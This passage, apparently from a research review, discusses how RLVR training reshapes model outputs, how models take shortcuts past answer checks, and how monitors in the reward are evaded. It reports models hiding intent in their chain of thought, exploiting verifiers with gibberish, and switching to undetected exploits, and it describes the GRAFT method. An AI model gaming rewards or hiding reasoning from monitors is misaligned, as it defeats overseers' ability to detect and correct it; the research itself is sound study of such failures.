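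Training can greatly change the form of answers without creating new abilities. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on 120 AIME problems. The trained model's responses were twice as long and nearly always began in one of a few ways, while almost every response from the base model had a different opening. Yet replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The base model continues from each replaced token, so a few replacements can redirect a whole response.

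Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models to follow instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length. After training, the models often answered mathematics problems immediately instead of working step by step. The change was greatest at the first token. On AIME problems, the token that became the most likely opening had an average probability of 1.9% in one model before training and 0.4% in the other. At 0.4%, about 40 of 10,000 labelled responses would begin with that token.

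Such shifts also affect what developers can reward or label later. When Wei and colleagues trained the larger model on mathematics instead, its pass@1 on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. They trained each configuration only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Lists in place of rules

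In the train task described earlier, some models listed the eastbound trains instead of finding a general rule. Helff and colleagues measured how often this happened by giving each model 1,000 tasks and checking every answer twice. The ordinary check tests whether the answer labels each train correctly. The stricter check repeats this test after renaming the trains and cars but leaving properties such as colour unchanged, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of named trains does not. An answer that passes only the ordinary check counts as a shortcut.

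| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 |

More than nine in ten shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when given more computation for reasoning, but it also found more real rules. None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR took a shortcut. They interpret this as a clear division between models trained with and without RLVR, but two OLMo models trained with RLVR also took none, and the classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption.

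Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence of the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the stricter check. In the first run, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero in the second run.

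Unlike most invalid steps in the grammar task, a complete list always passes the ordinary check. GRPO therefore makes lists more common on a task where the policy's attempted rules fail. The stricter check removes this incentive but detects only answers that depend on names. An answer that described each eastbound train by all its properties could pass both checks without stating a general rule.

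Checking only the final answer can also let flawed methods pass on science questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that models sometimes search for an answer that fits instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that RLVR encourages this, but includes no training experiment to test it.

### Learned monitors in the reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. Developers can try to prevent it by penalizing outputs flagged by a monitor, which is a program or model that looks for suspicious outputs. A learned monitor is a learned verifier, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes during training.

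OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* tested a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Adding the monitor to the reward produced better-behaved models when optimization was light. With too much optimization, the models still hacked the reward at a significant rate but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models also learned to evade two other monitors, a language-model judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations). With the judge, the policy ended only slightly above the base model and far below a policy trained without reward hacking. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors worked better. This agrees with the experiments described earlier, in which policies tolerated random errors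 but exploited systematic ones.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that a policy trained against a fine-tuned mathematical verifier began to exploit it after about 450 training iterations, mostly with single symbols or gibberish. Training against the same verifier before fine-tuning showed no such exploitation. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers may have weakened the verifier's ability to judge outputs unlike those answers, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

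Laboratories also report reward hacking in the training of their released models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites examples from OpenAI and Anthropic model cards. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experiment in coding environments with real, exploitable flaws, which Anthropic had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers first taught the model about possible exploits, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided. According to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning because of what the training data was teaching its models.

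### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward and colleagues, whose team included a researcher from Anthropic, propose GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), which uses a monitor in training without rewarding the model for evading it. GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to the model, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. The monitor determines which adapters an output updates but does not change the output's reward. Flagged outputs update only the forget adapter, while all other outputs update both. Developers delete the forget adapter before deployment.

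One test of GRAFT trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in a programming environment with three known exploits, one of which the monitor could detect. When flagged outputs were penalized, the detectable exploit disappeared, but another rose from 1.6% to about 26% of outputs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of outputs during training. After the forget adapter was deleted, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and in a version of the environment without exploits, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model.

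In that experiment, the undetectable exploits never became common under GRAFT. The policy already earned full reward from the detectable one, so training put little pressure on it to find others. The low final rate therefore doesn't show that deleting the adapter removes exploits the monitor misses. Experiments with a much smaller model on six simple tasks provide some evidence that it can. Undetected exploits occurred during training in some of those tasks, and GRAFT still reduced them.

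Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled only a fifth of the hacking sessions. When prompted to cheat, the fine-tuned model did so in none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before fine-tuning. The results without that prompt were less clear, and each method had only one run.

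GRAFT can fail if what the forget adapter learns from flagged exploits does not carry over to others, so it also relies on some similarity between known and unknown failures. Sometimes the policy produces only exploits during training and never practises the real task. If the monitor wrongly flags a correct new strategy, GRAFT may delete that too. For the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers used only simple rules as monitors, chose their blind spots, and picked environments where penalties were known to fail. The results do not show how GRAFT would work with a learned monitor, or how often it would be needed.

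### Why reported cases are a biased sample

An exploit appears in an incident report only if somebody notices it. Suppose two exploits each occur 1,000 times, and developers detect half of the first kind and 1% of the second. Their records will contain 500 cases of the first and 10 of the second. If they then train against the detected cases, the first kind may vanish while the second continues. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* similarly warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may push a model toward kinds that are harder to observe. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot determine how much exploitation remains.

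Searching for exploits before they become common only partly helps. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a method for eliciting exploits from a policy while they are still improbable. Early in training, the method underestimated how often they occur by orders of magnitude.

Many known cases also result from a gap in a specification rather than a learned verifier's failure to extrapolate. In the train task, a better rule would change the ordinary check's verdict on lists, but more labelled examples would not.

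Researchers need to know an output's true label and how common such outputs were in the verifier's training data before they can attribute an error to support mismatch. Developers seldom publish that data. Dai and colleagues had it because they trained the verifier themselves, but their comparison could not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of selecting outputs for high scores. A stronger test would add correctly labelled examples of the new kind to the training data and check whether the verifier stops making the error. If the people who label the data follow an incomplete rule, a learned verifier can acquire the same gap as a fixed program, and more labels from those people will not fix it.
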